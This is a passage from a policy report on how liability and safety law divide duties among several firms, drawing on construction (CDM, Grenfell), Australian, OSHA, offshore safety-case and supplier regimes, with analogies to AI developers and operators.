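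One response is to let the victim collect the whole loss from any liable firm, which lawyers call joint and several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz examine what happens when one of the two firms at the landfill has no money and the law does not require proof of fault. The other firm then faces the entire bill. Neither this rule nor liability for only one's own share is better in every case, because the effect depends on how much money the other firm has. If it is rich, it becomes very careful. If it has moderate assets, it would be careful if liable only for its own share, but the larger bill may lead it to act as though it too had nothing to lose.

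Shavell lists other remedies. The law can make a wealthier party liable for harm caused by a poorer one over which it has some control, as it does with employers and employees. A bank that hires a start-up to build an agent would then have a reason to insist on tests before using the agent. The law can also set minimum assets for entering a business, although this could keep out small firms whose products are safe. Direct regulation requires the precaution itself, so it does not depend on the firm's ability to pay for an accident. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require, and a fine has little effect on a firm with no money.

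### When the firms could bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that private bargaining could sometimes make the choice of liability rule unimportant. Suppose the developer is liable for the whole loss. The operator's checks would save the developer $30,000 and cost the operator $15,000, so the developer could pay the operator $20,000 to carry them out and both would gain. If the operator were liable instead, it could pay the developer to train the model better. Both firms take care either way, and the rule only affects how much money each ends up with.

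Calabresi and Melamed stress that this argument requires everyone to have perfect knowledge and nothing to stand in the way of a deal. Business customers sometimes come fairly close to these conditions. Shavell gives the example of companies that buy commercial freezers and understand how the freezers break down. A warranty that covers the motor but not the cooling system gives the manufacturer a reason to build a reliable motor and the buyer a reason to maintain the cooling system.

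Such a deal fails if neither side can check what the other does. The developer might pay the operator $20,000 for staff checks, and the operator could keep the money and skip them. A developer that expects this will not offer the payment. Promising compensation for a breach does not help much if the operator could not afford to pay it. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Decentralization and Collusion* (1998), Coase's result does not hold because there are limits on what the parties can be made to pay.

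A developer may also have too little reason to take care because it often trains its model before it negotiates with customers. Suppose the operator is liable and the developer has already spent $20,000 on care that saves the operator $40,000. If they split the saving equally, the developer only breaks even, and with a weaker bargaining position it loses money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. It finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates do not fully reward that investment. The result is similar when the provider is liable for accidents. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophes.

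Bargaining between the firms does least for third parties. If the people whose files are at risk bear the whole loss, the developer and the operator save nothing by taking care, so they have no reason to bargain over it. The victims could in principle pay the firms $35,000 for precautions that would save the victims $70,000, but they do not know that the agent exists, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

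Partial liability may not be enough either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms using AI will check its work too little whenever they bear only part of the harm, and that checking disappears as their share approaches zero. In the worked example, each precaution costs half of what it saves. If the firms together expect to pay for less than half of the harm, they would take neither precaution, even if they bargained perfectly with each other.

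## How does construction law name its duty holders?

On a building site, bargaining between firms fails to protect other firms' workers, among others. A bricklayer can fall through a hole that a plumbing firm left uncovered, even if the two firms have no contract with each other.

In September 1976, a fire killed eight men on HMS Glasgow, a warship that the shipbuilder Swan Hunter was fitting out. A subcontractor's employee had left an oxygen hose connected overnight, and the leaked oxygen made the fire spread fast when a welder started work the next morning. Swan Hunter had given a booklet on the dangers of oxygen to its own employees but not to the subcontractors' workers. In *R v Swan Hunter Shipbuilders* (1981), the Court of Appeal upheld the company's conviction, holding that an employer may have to inform and instruct other firms' workers to keep its own employees safe.

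The shipyard had one firm in overall charge, but a building project may have a client who knows little about construction, an architect who does most of their work before building starts, and contractors who come and go. British and European law gradually responded by naming the roles in a project and assigning safety duties to each.

### Robens and the 1974 Act

In 1970 the British government set up a committee on workplace safety under Lord Robens. In its 1972 report, the committee counted nine main groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 supporting sets of detailed rules. It thought so much law encouraged firms to treat safety as the government's job. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022), the committee proposed instead that whoever creates a risk should manage it, in consultation with the people exposed to it, and that the law should set goals rather than prescribe methods.

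The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put most of this into effect and created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act. Under the Act, an employer must protect its employees and anyone else its business may affect, such as a contractor's workers or a passer-by. Myers, a former HSE official, describes these general duties as the common law duty of care turned into criminal law.

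Most of the duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". The classic explanation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

This is stricter than the economists' test of lowest total cost. Suppose a precaution costs £12,000 and reduces the expected loss by £10,000. It would fail the economists' test, but a firm would normally have to take it under the 1974 Act, because £12,000 is not grossly out of proportion to £10,000. If the precaution cost £500,000, the firm could refuse. Under the Act, an accused firm must also prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, much as Herbosch suggests for AI.

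General duties can apply to several firms at once, but a jury may have to work out afterwards which of them fell short. In October 2018 a window fell 26 storeys from the Corniche, a London tower block, and killed Mick Ferris, a coach driver. According to Black Country Radio's *Developers found guilty after man 53 crushed by falling window*, four firms stood trial on the same charges under the 1974 Act. The jury convicted the developer and a specialist contractor, but cleared the architects and the engineering consultants. The court fined the two convicted firms £1.3 million in total, according to HSE's *Two major companies sentenced over death of man killed by window*.

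A general duty also leaves open who should coordinate the firms' plans. Two contractors may each use a method that is safe on its own but dangerous in combination, such as when one welds while the other sprays solvent in the next room.

### Three attempts at a coordinator

The European Community's *Council Directive 92/57/EEC* (1992) covers safety on temporary construction sites. Its preamble attributes many accidents to poor coordination between firms that work at the same time or one after another. It also states, without giving a source, that poor design choices or planning played a part in more than half of site accidents. The Directive therefore requires the client, or a project supervisor acting for the client, to appoint a safety coordinator for the design stage and another for the building stage whenever a site has more than one contractor.

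Britain implemented the Directive through the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, known as CDM. The first version, from 1994, took effect in March 1995. It assigned the building stage to a principal contractor and the design stage to a new role, the planning supervisor. Clients could also appoint an agent to take over their legal duties. Critics complained that planning supervisors often arrived after the important design decisions, had little authority over designers and mostly produced paperwork.

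The 2007 version replaced the planning supervisor with a "CDM co-ordinator", who was supposed to advise the client, and gave the client more responsibility for making the system work. It also no longer let clients hand their duties to an agent. But in a 2014 consultation, HSE said clients still tended to appoint co-ordinators too late and with too few resources, and many co-ordinators were not properly part of the design team.

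*The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, the current version, therefore replaced the co-ordinator with the principal designer. According to the *Explanatory Note* (2015), the new role is more central because its holder must be a designer with control over the pre-construction phase, when the project is designed and prepared. The 2015 version also requires clients to make these appointments on any project likely to involve more than one contractor, whereas the 2007 version required them only on projects large enough to notify to the regulator.

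The *Explanatory Note* points out that the principal contractor's core duties needed only minor changes in 2015. This is probably because the principal contractor already ran the site and could stop unsafe work. The planning supervisor and the co-ordinator were supposed to influence designs that other people controlled, and Britain had to redesign that job twice.

### The roles in the 2015 Regulations

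| Role | How someone gets it | Main duty | Main document or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Has a project carried out | Arrange for the project to be managed safely, with enough time and money | Supplies pre-construction information |
| Designer | Prepares or changes a design in the course of business | Remove or reduce foreseeable risks | Describes the risks that remain |
| Principal designer | Client appoints in writing | Plan and coordinate safety before building starts | Prepares the health and safety file |
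| Contractor | Carries out, manages or controls building work | Plan, manage and monitor its own work | Writes the construction phase plan if it is the only contractor |
| Principal contractor | Client appoints in writing | Plan and coordinate safety during building | Writes the construction phase plan |
| Worker | Works under a contractor's control | Take care and report dangers | Receives instructions and a site induction |

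The client comes first because it chooses the other firms and decides how much time and money they have. HSE's *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015) explains that clients need not manage the work themselves, because most are not construction experts. They must arrange for someone else to manage it and check that the arrangements continue to work. A client that sets an impossible deadline could breach this duty even if it never visits the site.

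A firm is a designer because of the work it does, whatever it calls itself. HSE counts anyone who selects products for a building as a designer, since that choice can create a hazard. Even a public authority may become a designer if it insists on a feature that the law does not require, such as a flat roof without edge protection. One firm can also hold several roles if it is competent in each.

The client must appoint the principal designer and principal contractor as soon as practicable, and always before building starts. HSE recommends appointing the principal designer at the concept stage if possible. Once a design is complete, moving heavy equipment from the roof to the ground, for example, may mean redrawing much of the building.

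The Regulations make both sides of an appointment responsible for competence. Designers and contractors must have the skills, knowledge and experience for the job, and organisations must also have suitable systems and resources. Whoever appoints them must take reasonable steps to check this, and they must refuse work they are not fit to do. Contractors may take on workers who are still learning, but must supervise them appropriately.

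A client who has never commissioned a building may not know that these duties exist, so designers and contractors must not begin work until they are satisfied that the client is aware of them. The rule uses the knowledge of firms that work under the Regulations every day to make up for the client's inexperience.

The duty holders pass information to each other through a few set documents. The client gives pre-construction information, such as structural drawings or an asbestos survey, to every designer and contractor it appoints or is considering. The client must obtain any of this information that it lacks but could reasonably get. The principal contractor uses this information and the designers' warnings to write the construction phase plan, which contains the site rules and safety arrangements. The principal designer prepares the health and safety file for people who will work on the building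 in future.

HSE warns that too much information can hide the important points, and advises designers to concentrate on significant risks, particularly unusual ones that a competent contractor might miss. Robens' committee had similar worries about paperwork. According to Myers, the regulators at first refused to publish a template for the safety policy that the 1974 Act required, because they wanted firms to think about their risks rather than copy a form.

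Firms must also cooperate with everyone else on the project and with people on neighbouring sites, even without a contract between them. Workers must report dangers to whoever controls their work. Myers notes that the main duty under the 1974 Act stays with the employer, though people often misread employees' duties as making them as responsible as management.

### One rooflight, from drawing to repair

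A rooflight is a window set into a roof, and a person who steps on a fragile one can fall through. HSE's *Fragile surfaces* attributes 22% of fatal falls from height in construction to fragile surfaces of all kinds. The hazard begins with a design decision and may injure someone decades later.

Suppose a company commissions a warehouse and wants daylight inside. The designer should first ask whether the danger of falls can be designed out. Windows in the walls might provide enough light, or the designer could specify rooflights strong enough to hold a person. *Health and Safety in Roof Work*, a guide from the roofing trade body NFRC, describes such rooflights as commonplace in new buildings. The designer could also put the air-conditioning units on the ground, so that fewer people need to go onto the roof.

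If some risk remains, the designer tells the principal designer which parts of the roof are fragile. The principal designer passes the warning to the principal contractor for the construction phase plan and records it in the health and safety file. The plan might require nets under the roof and covers over every opening. The roofing contractor installs these, explains them to its workers and checks that they stay in place. A worker who notices a missing cover must report it.

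At the end of the project the client receives the file. If the client sells the warehouse, it must give the file to the buyer and explain its purpose. Fifteen years later the roof leaks, and the rooflights may be brittle and hidden under paint. The new owner passes the file's warning to the repair firm, which can then plan to work from a platform below the roof instead of walking on it. The architect's warning has reached a firm the architect has never heard of, well beyond what Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the accountability horizon.

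The system depends on every firm passing the warning on and acting on it. HSE notes that people doing small, short maintenance and cleaning jobs suffer a disproportionate share of injuries. An owner might not bother to look for the file for jobs like these.

James Cranswick, a 26-year-old scaffolder, was carrying materials across a warehouse roof in Keighley, Yorkshire, when he stepped on a skylight and fell more than six metres onto concrete. The skylights were "almost invisible", according to HSE's *CCTV footage captures harrowing moment worker falls through roof* (2026), and Cranswick did not know any part of the roof was fragile. He broke an arm and a leg and injured his head.

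Both the principal contractor, STM360, and Cranswick's firm, Clover Access Systems, had failed to plan, manage and monitor the work. Each pleaded guilty to breaching the regulation for its own role. In June 2026 magistrates fined STM360 £53,300 and Clover, which is now in liquidation, £26,000. Neither firm could avoid liability by blaming the other, because STM360's duty as principal contractor to coordinate the site did not replace Clover's duty as contractor to manage its own work.

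### When the client appoints nobody

A list of roles doesn't guarantee that each one will be filled. The 2015 Regulations deal with this through default assignment, a rule that determines who holds a role's duties when nobody has been appointed to it.

Under regulation 5, a commercial client that fails to appoint a principal designer or principal contractor must perform that role's duties itself. The 2007 version also treated the client as holding any role it left unfilled.

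Without this rule, a client could save the fee for a principal contractor and leave nobody with the duty to coordinate the site. Prosecutors could charge the client with failing to make the appointment, but nobody in particular might be responsible for the uncovered holes and missing guard rails. Default assignment removes most of the saving, because the client must either coordinate the site itself, which it may not know how to do, or commit further offences as the work goes on. Paying a competent firm will usually be cheaper and less risky.

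The client is also the right party to put under this pressure because it controls the budget and chooses the contractors. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, it is well placed to find the "cheapest avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, even if it could not safely put up a scaffold itself.

Selliah Sivaneswaran demolished a block of flats he owned in Mitcham, south London, to build new ones, but did not appoint a principal contractor. Workers threw debris from an unguarded roof and risked falling up to four metres through holes in the floors. HSE halted the work in October 2016, but found in January 2017 that it had restarted while the site was still unsafe. In *Building Owner Prosecuted Over Serious Safety Breaches*, the inspector explains that the principal contractor's duties "fell on him" because he had not appointed one. He pleaded guilty to breaching the client's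 duties and the principal contractor's, and the court fined him £200,000.

The rule made Sivaneswaran easier to prosecute, but it did not make him competent or the site safe. HSE learned of the danger only because a member of the public complained. A client who expects no inspection may still risk appointing nobody.

Regulation 7 passes a domestic client's duties to others on the project. A domestic client is someone who has work done on their own home, or a relative's, outside any business. HSE's *Are you a domestic client?* explains that many such people have little or no experience of managing a construction project. If there is one contractor, it takes on the client's duties as well as its own. If there are several, the principal contractor takes on the client's duties, unless the client and the principal designer agree in writing that the designer will.

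If the homeowner appoints nobody, the designer in control of the design stage automatically becomes the principal designer, and the contractor in control of the building work becomes the principal contractor. A builder therefore cannot avoid the role by not telling the customer about it. HSE's *Construction company fined after joiner suffers life-changing injuries in skylight fall* (2026) reports a fine for a principal contractor after Adam Kirkpatrick, a joiner it had hired, fell through an unsecured skylight opening at a house in Altrincham, near Manchester, and suffered a complete spinal cord injury.

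A commercial client must take reasonable steps to ensure that the principal contractor does its job. On a domestic project, that duty usually passes to the principal contractor. This relieves homeowners of duties that few of them could perform, but it leaves the contractor to check itself.

The Regulations similarly assign responsibility when several organisations commission a building together or when a designer works abroad. The organisations can agree in writing which of them will be the client. If they do not, HSE warns that they may all have the client's duties. When the designer is abroad, the British firm that commissioned the design must ensure that the designer's duties are met. If the firm that commissioned it is also abroad, this responsibility falls on the client, unless the client is a homeowner.

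A commercial client can pay others to coordinate safety but remains responsible for choosing them carefully and checking that they do the work. An inspector quoted in The Construction Index's *Housing developer fined for lack of interest in safety* said, "Clients cannot delegate their health and safety responsibilities." The Directive expressly provides that appointing a coordinator does not relieve the client of its responsibilities for the coordinator's tasks. The British version requires the client to take reasonable steps to see that the principal designer and principal contractor comply.

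Courts can punish individuals as well as companies. HSE's *Construction client sentenced after worker found dead on site* reports that Moses Meisels, the client for a synagogue extension in Hackney, received a suspended 12-week prison sentence for dangerous conditions on the site. He had repeatedly ignored warnings about unprotected holes and work beyond the scaffold's edge barriers. Inspectors found the dangerous conditions after police discovered a worker dead on the site, but the worker had died of natural causes.

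### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside through combustible cladding installed during a refurbishment completed the year before. The client for the refurbishment was the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which ran the borough's council housing. Rydon was the principal contractor and Artelia was the CDM co-ordinator. Studio E was the architect, Harley Facades designed and installed the cladding as a subcontractor, and Exova advised on fire safety.

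The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that everyone involved in choosing materials for the outer wall thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. Studio E, the architect, was responsible for designing the wall and choosing the materials, but did not recognise that the cladding was dangerous. Harley paid too little attention to fire because it assumed that others on the project, and ultimately the council's building inspectors, would ensure that the design was safe, which the inspectors failed to do.

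Exova's part shows how a known task can be left undone when several firms are involved. Exova wrote in its fire safety report that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside of the building, but that a later version would confirm this. Exova never produced that version, and nobody else made sure that it did, although anyone reading the report could see that the work was unfinished.

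The inquiry also found that companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation had dishonestly misled customers about fire safety, so confusion about roles was only part of the explanation. Better coordination would have helped only if someone had questioned the manufacturers' claims.

The CDM roles did not prevent any of this, partly because they had a different purpose. They mainly protect people who build, maintain or clean a structure, and those who use it as a workplace. The designer's duty in the 2015 Regulations lists these groups and does not mention people who will live in the finished building. Fire safety for residents came under the Building Regulations, which set technical standards but at that time had no equivalent named roles. A project could therefore have a principal contractor for site safety but nobody with a clear duty to coordinate the fire safety of the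 design.

### The Building Safety Act 2022

After the fire, the government asked the engineer Judith Hackitt to review the rules. Her final report, in 2018, recommended duty holders modelled on the CDM roles and a "golden thread" of information that would stay with a building throughout its life. The Building Safety Act 2022 gave legal force to much of this.

Since October 2023, building projects in England have needed a principal designer and a principal contractor for compliance with the Building Regulations. The *Competence and dutyholder draft regulations* that preceded the change use CDM's titles and much of its wording, but attach the roles to the building's technical standards. The same firm can hold both a CDM role and a Building Regulations role. For tall residential buildings, a new Building Safety Regulator must also approve the design before construction starts and the finished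 work before residents move in.

Once people live in a residential building at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, the Act makes anyone who owns its shared parts, or has a legal duty to repair them, an "accountable person". If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is normally the principal accountable person. Nobody has to appoint an accountable person, and an owner who hires a managing agent remains accountable.

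Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and structural failure, and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person must register the building and prepare a report explaining how it is safe. They must also keep the golden thread in electronic form, up to date and available to those who need it. A CDM file records what future construction workers need to know, but the golden thread must also show how the building keeps its residents safe.

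The inquiry thought that the new roles still needed strengthening. It recommended that each application to build or refurbish a tall residential building include a statement, signed by a senior manager at the principal designer, that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe. It also recommended licensing principal contractors on such buildings, so that a client could hire only a firm the regulator had approved.

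## How do other safety laws divide duties among several firms?

Construction law can name its duty holders in advance because most building projects have a client, designers and contractors. Other workplaces vary too much for a standard list of roles. A factory, for example, may use agency workers, outside cleaners and imported machines. Laws for these workplaces assign duties according to who can influence a risk, who caused or supervised it, who operates the site, or who supplied the equipment.

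### Concurrent duties in Australia

In 2011 Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, produced a model Work Health and Safety Act, which every government in the country except Victoria's has adopted. The model has effect only where a government puts it into law, so details differ between states, according to Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* page.

The Act's main duty falls on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", which includes companies, sole traders and public bodies. Each must protect the workers it engages and any other workers whose activities it influences or directs, so far as is reasonably practicable. It must also avoid putting anyone else at risk through its work.

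Several firms may therefore owe the same duty to the same worker at once (concurrent duties). Under section 16, each firm must meet the full standard even if another firm has the same duty, and must do so to the extent that it can influence and control the matter. Control that a firm has given up by agreement still counts, so a firm can't surrender its right to inspect a site and then argue that it had no control there.

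Under section 14 nobody can transfer a duty to someone else, and section 272 voids any contract term that tries to transfer, limit or exclude one. A firm may pay a specialist to make a machine safe, but it is still responsible for meeting its own duty if the specialist does a poor job. Lawyers call such a duty non-delegable.

SafeWork SA's *Primary duty of care*, guidance from South Australia's regulator, gives the example of a labour hire company that supplies workers to a host business. Both owe the workers a duty. Suppose the host is a sawmill with an unguarded blade. The host can fit a guard or stop the saw. The labour hire company can't alter the saw, but it can visit the mill before sending anyone, check what training the workers will get and refuse to supply them until the blade has a guard.

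The "extent" of a firm's control determines which steps it must take, not its percentage of the blame. The labour hire company must take every reasonably practicable step within its own power to get a guard in place, and so must the mill. If neither acts, the regulator can prosecute both.

Section 46 requires firms with duties over the same matter to consult, cooperate and coordinate with each other, so far as is reasonably practicable. The mill and the labour hire company would need to agree on who trains the workers and who the workers should report faults to. This addresses the mistake at Grenfell Tower, where each firm assumed that another was checking the cladding.

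But section 46 does not put anyone in charge of the discussion. Four firms that all deal with each other have six relationships to manage, and ten firms have 45. If one of the ten acted as coordinator, as a principal contractor does on a British building site, the other nine could each deal mainly with that firm.

Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) suggests that firms still find the duties hard to apply. The review received 118 written responses and more than 900 survey responses. Industry groups and safety professionals wanted practical guidance on what is "reasonably practicable" and on how the law applies to increasingly complex chains of contracts. Small business representatives and some lawyers complained that regulators concentrate on small firms because they are easier to prosecute. The review did not test these opinions, but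 regulators do have to choose which firms to charge when several with concurrent duties have broken the law.

### Four roles on an American worksite

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) classifies firms after it finds a hazard. OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) sets out which firms at a shared workplace inspectors can cite, or formally accuse of a violation. The policy covers every industry. The firms' duties come from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and the detailed standards that OSHA makes under it, and the policy does not add to them.

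An inspector decides which of four roles, if any, a firm has, then whether it did enough to meet the obligations of each role.

| Role | What gives a firm the role | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Creating employer | It caused the hazard | Avoid creating hazards, even if they endanger only other firms' workers |
| Exposing employer | Its own employees face the hazard | Fix the hazard if it has the authority; otherwise ask for a repair, warn its employees and protect them another way |
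| Correcting employer | It is responsible for fixing the hazard, for example by maintaining guard rails | Take reasonable care to find and fix hazards |
| Controlling employer | It has general authority over the site | Take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations |

In one of OSHA's examples, a firm cleans a factory floor every day around a large hole with no guard rails. The firm has no authority to install rails, so it asks the factory's operator to install them, and the operator refuses. OSHA can still cite the cleaning firm as an exposing employer, because it could have given its workers harnesses and did not.

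A controlling employer does not have to inspect as often, or know the trade as well, as the specialist firm it hired. How much it must check depends on the size of the project, how quickly the hazards change and the specialist's safety record. It must also act on what it finds. OSHA gives the example of a general contractor that repeatedly points out a painting firm's failure to protect workers from falls but does nothing more. OSHA can cite the contractor for having no system of escalating penalties to make the painting firm comply.

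The contract does not always determine who has control. In another example, a construction manager's contract states that it has no right to enforce safety rules, but the manager sets the schedule. A subcontractor asks to delay its work until the guard rails are in place. If the manager refuses, OSHA can cite it for the fall hazard. An architect who inspects the work and points out dangers but cannot require anyone to fix them is not a controlling employer.

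### Whether American courts accept the policy

The 1970 Act imposes two duties on employers. The General Duty Clause requires an employer to protect its own employees from recognised serious hazards. A second clause requires employers to comply with OSHA's standards and does not specify whose workers must be in danger, so OSHA uses it to cite controlling employers. If no standard covers a hazard, OSHA can use only the General Duty Clause, which applies to employers whose own employees are exposed, and it cannot cite a firm that only supervises the site.

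For decades the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that OSHA's rules protected only an employer's own workers. It changed its position in a case about a library construction site in Austin, Texas. Hensel Phelps was the general contractor, and CVI was working for one of its subcontractors. According to Justia's *Acosta v. Hensel Phelps Construction Co* (2018), Hensel Phelps's superintendent told CVI's manager to send his employees back to an excavation. That day an OSHA officer found the employees beside an unprotected wall of earth, with the superintendent present. OSHA cited both firms.

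The Fifth Circuit upheld OSHA's power to cite Hensel Phelps under the agency's multi-employer citation policy. Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Upholds OSHA's Multi-Employer Citation Policy* reports that seven other federal appeals courts had already rejected challenges to the policy.

The legal basis of the Fifth Circuit's ruling is now weaker. According to the law firm Pappas Grubbs, the court relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024) but said this did not by itself undo earlier rulings. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit used its own reading of the 1970 Act to strike down an OSHA rule on recording mental illness, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A contractor in Texas therefore has more reason to challenge the policy than in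 2018.

A recent case in Georgia left the validity of OSHA's multi-employer citation policy undecided. Fama Construction won roofing contracts and hired other firms to do the work. In March 2019 an OSHA inspector saw a worker on a roof in Dawsonville without fall protection. The citations came to more than $153,000. Fama said it was "merely a matchmaker" between builders and roofers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Employer OSHA Citation Appeal Meets Eleventh Circuit Doubt* (2025).

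In February 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026), the appeals court for Georgia and two neighbouring states, upheld the citations. It noted that OSHA had inspected Fama's sites at least seven times since 2013 and found violations every time. The court could not consider Fama's challenge to the policy because Fama had not raised it at an earlier stage, as Rath and Idzik (2026) explain in *Eleventh Circuit Considered Economic Feasibility Defense for Employer's Alleged Failure to Supervise*. Fama also argued that it could not afford to hire a supervisor, but the court replied that there were other ways to protect the roofers.

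According to Rath and Idzik, OSHA suggested that Fama had kept its involvement small "likely in an attempt to avoid OSH Act liability". Basing duties on control gives firms a reason to keep less control. An integrator that could pause its customers' AI agents might remove the pause button if the law would otherwise treat it as a controlling employer. Australia's Act partly guards against this by counting control that a firm has given up by agreement, but a firm that never had control may still avoid some responsibility.

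### The safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that a contractor had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped where the valve had been. The platform's permit system should have told the night shift that the maintenance was unfinished.

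Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each installation have a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies what could cause a major accident and shows how it will control the risk. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) traces the idea to the chemical industry. After an explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy two years later, British regulations required manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances to submit safety cases to HSE. HSE could demand improvements until it was satisfied, but it did not formally approve the cases.

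The offshore regulations of 1992 went further. An operator could not lawfully run an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case, and could be prosecuted for not following the procedures in it. Suppose an operator's safety case requires two signatures before anyone restarts a pump. Restarting it with one signature would be an offence even if no gas leaked, although the operator, not Parliament, wrote the signature rule. Cullen calls this arrangement "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

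The 2015 regulations that now govern British offshore installations still require an accepted safety case, and the operator must show that it can manage its contractors and subcontractors. On Piper Alpha, this would have included explaining how the night shift would learn that a contractor had removed a valve.

The general duties of the 1974 Act also make an operator answerable for contractors' work. *R v Associated Octel* (1996) concerned a chemical plant classed as a major-hazard site. A specialist contractor's employee was repairing a tank lining with a flammable solvent that he kept in an open bucket. The bulb of his lamp broke and ignited the vapour, burning him badly. Octel argued that the contractor had been free to choose its own method. The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction because maintaining the plant was part of Octel's own business. The contractor still had its own duty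 to its employee, so both firms had duties even though Octel was the operator in charge.

Cullen describes controls of this kind as "very much the exception" in safety law. The operator has to do a lot of work, and the regulator needs enough expertise to find the weak points in a long technical document. He also reports an official committee's concern that strict licensing tends to move responsibility from the operator to the licensing body. Formal acceptance of a safety case carries some of the same risk, since an operator might treat it as proof that the site is safe.

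### What suppliers must test and tell

An operator may be unable to find a fault built into a machine. Section 6 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* therefore places duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies equipment for use at work. These are often called upstream duties, because they apply before the equipment reaches its user.

A firm that makes dough mixers for bakeries must make them safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, for people who set up, use, clean or maintain them. The original 1974 wording covered equipment only when "properly used", but Parliament removed that limit in 1987. If the maker could reasonably foresee a cleaner reaching into the bowl against the instructions, it now has to consider that risk.

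The maker must do the tests needed to make the mixer safe, and any research necessary to find and reduce risks. It does not have to repeat someone else's tests if it is reasonable to rely on the results. The bakery must receive adequate information about the use the mixer was designed or tested for, and about the conditions that keep it safe, such as switching off the power before cleaning.

These duties continue after the sale. If the maker learns two years later that the safety switch sticks in cold rooms and that this creates a serious risk, it must warn the bakeries it supplied, so far as is reasonably practicable. This addresses the problem Reed and colleagues identify in AI supply chains, where the firm that knows how a product fails is often not the firm using it.

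Section 6 limits each supplier's duties to matters within its control and excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But an importer cannot excuse itself by saying that a foreign manufacturer controlled the design. Otherwise, British courts might be unable to reach any supplier responsible for a dangerous imported machine.

A customer can also take over part of the duty. If the bakery promises in writing to fit its own guard, the promise relieves the maker, to a reasonable extent, of its duty to make the mixer safe, but the maker must still provide information. This arrangement suits a customer that knows its premises better than the maker does, but a supplier with more bargaining power could use it to push safety work onto a small buyer.

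Australia's model Act has similar duties in sections 22 to 26, with no equivalent exception for written promises. It also goes further by requiring designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to give current safety information to people who use the equipment and ask for it. A bakery that bought its mixer second-hand could therefore ask a manufacturer with which it has no contract, but it would have to know that there was something to ask about.

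### Comparing the four designs

Suppose gas escapes from a valve at a chemical plant and burns an agency worker. The valve's maker knew the seal could fail in cold weather but never warned the plant. A maintenance contractor forgot to shut off the pipe, and the plant's operator did not check.

Under Australia's Act, all four firms could have breached a duty, and a court would consider what each could have done. OSHA could treat the contractor as the creating employer, the agency as an exposing employer and the operator as the controlling employer, but its categories would not cover a valve maker that was never on the site. A safety-case regulator would first ask whether the operator had followed its own procedure for shutting off pipes. Section 6 would apply to the valve maker, whatever the other firms had done.

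| Design | Clarity before an accident | Overlap | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent duties | Low: each firm must judge its own influence | High, by design | Consultation among many firms | Nobody has to lead |
| Roles by conduct | Medium: OSHA publishes examples, but roles depend on the facts | Several firms can share a hazard | Supervision of other firms | Suppliers off the site, and supervisors where no standard applies |
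| Safety case | High: the operator is known and its plan is written down | Lower, though contractors keep their own duties | Preparing and reviewing each case | Sites too small or too ordinary to need one |
| Suppliers' duties | High on who is responsible, lower on which uses are foreseeable | Designer, maker, importer and seller may all be liable | Testing and research | Changes and misuse that the supplier could not foresee or control |

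Overlapping duties are useful when one firm's precaution can make up for another's mistake. In the valve accident, a warning from the maker, a closed pipe or a proper check by the operator might each have prevented the injury. But overlapping duties are wasteful when several firms repeat the same check, and dangerous when each firm expects another to do it. Australia's duty to consult is meant to deal with both problems, though it works only if the firms know about each other.

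The safety case avoids much of this confusion. Its expense is reasonable when one accident could kill hundreds of people, but would be hard to justify for a bakery. The operator must also understand the whole site. If the valve maker has withheld what it knows about the seal, even a careful operator may write a thorough safety case that omits the most important hazard.

Suppliers can often test more cheaply than their customers. If a proper test of a valve's design costs its maker £50,000 and the maker sells 1,000 valves, the test adds £50 to the cost of each. If 1,000 customers each ran a simpler test for £2,000, they would spend £2 million and might still miss a design fault. Someone at each plant still has to check that the valve is connected to the right pipe, because the maker's test cannot show this.

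Britain therefore uses several of these designs together. Section 6 of the 1974 Act applies to the valve maker, the Act's general duties apply to the contractor, the agency and the operator, and the major-hazard rules require the operator to plan for the whole site. Together they leave fewer gaps than any one design, but a small contractor may need a lawyer to work out which duties it has.

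## Did naming duty holders reduce construction accidents?

Deaths on British building sites fell from 154 in 1989–90 to 25 in 2025–26, but the fall can't all be credited to the CDM Regulations, which first named duty holders on these sites in 1995. More than half of it came before the regulations took effect, and deaths have also fallen in industries that have no such roles. Most studies of CDM, and of the European Directive behind it, either relied on firms' opinions or could not separate the law's effect from other changes at the time.

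### What would count as evidence

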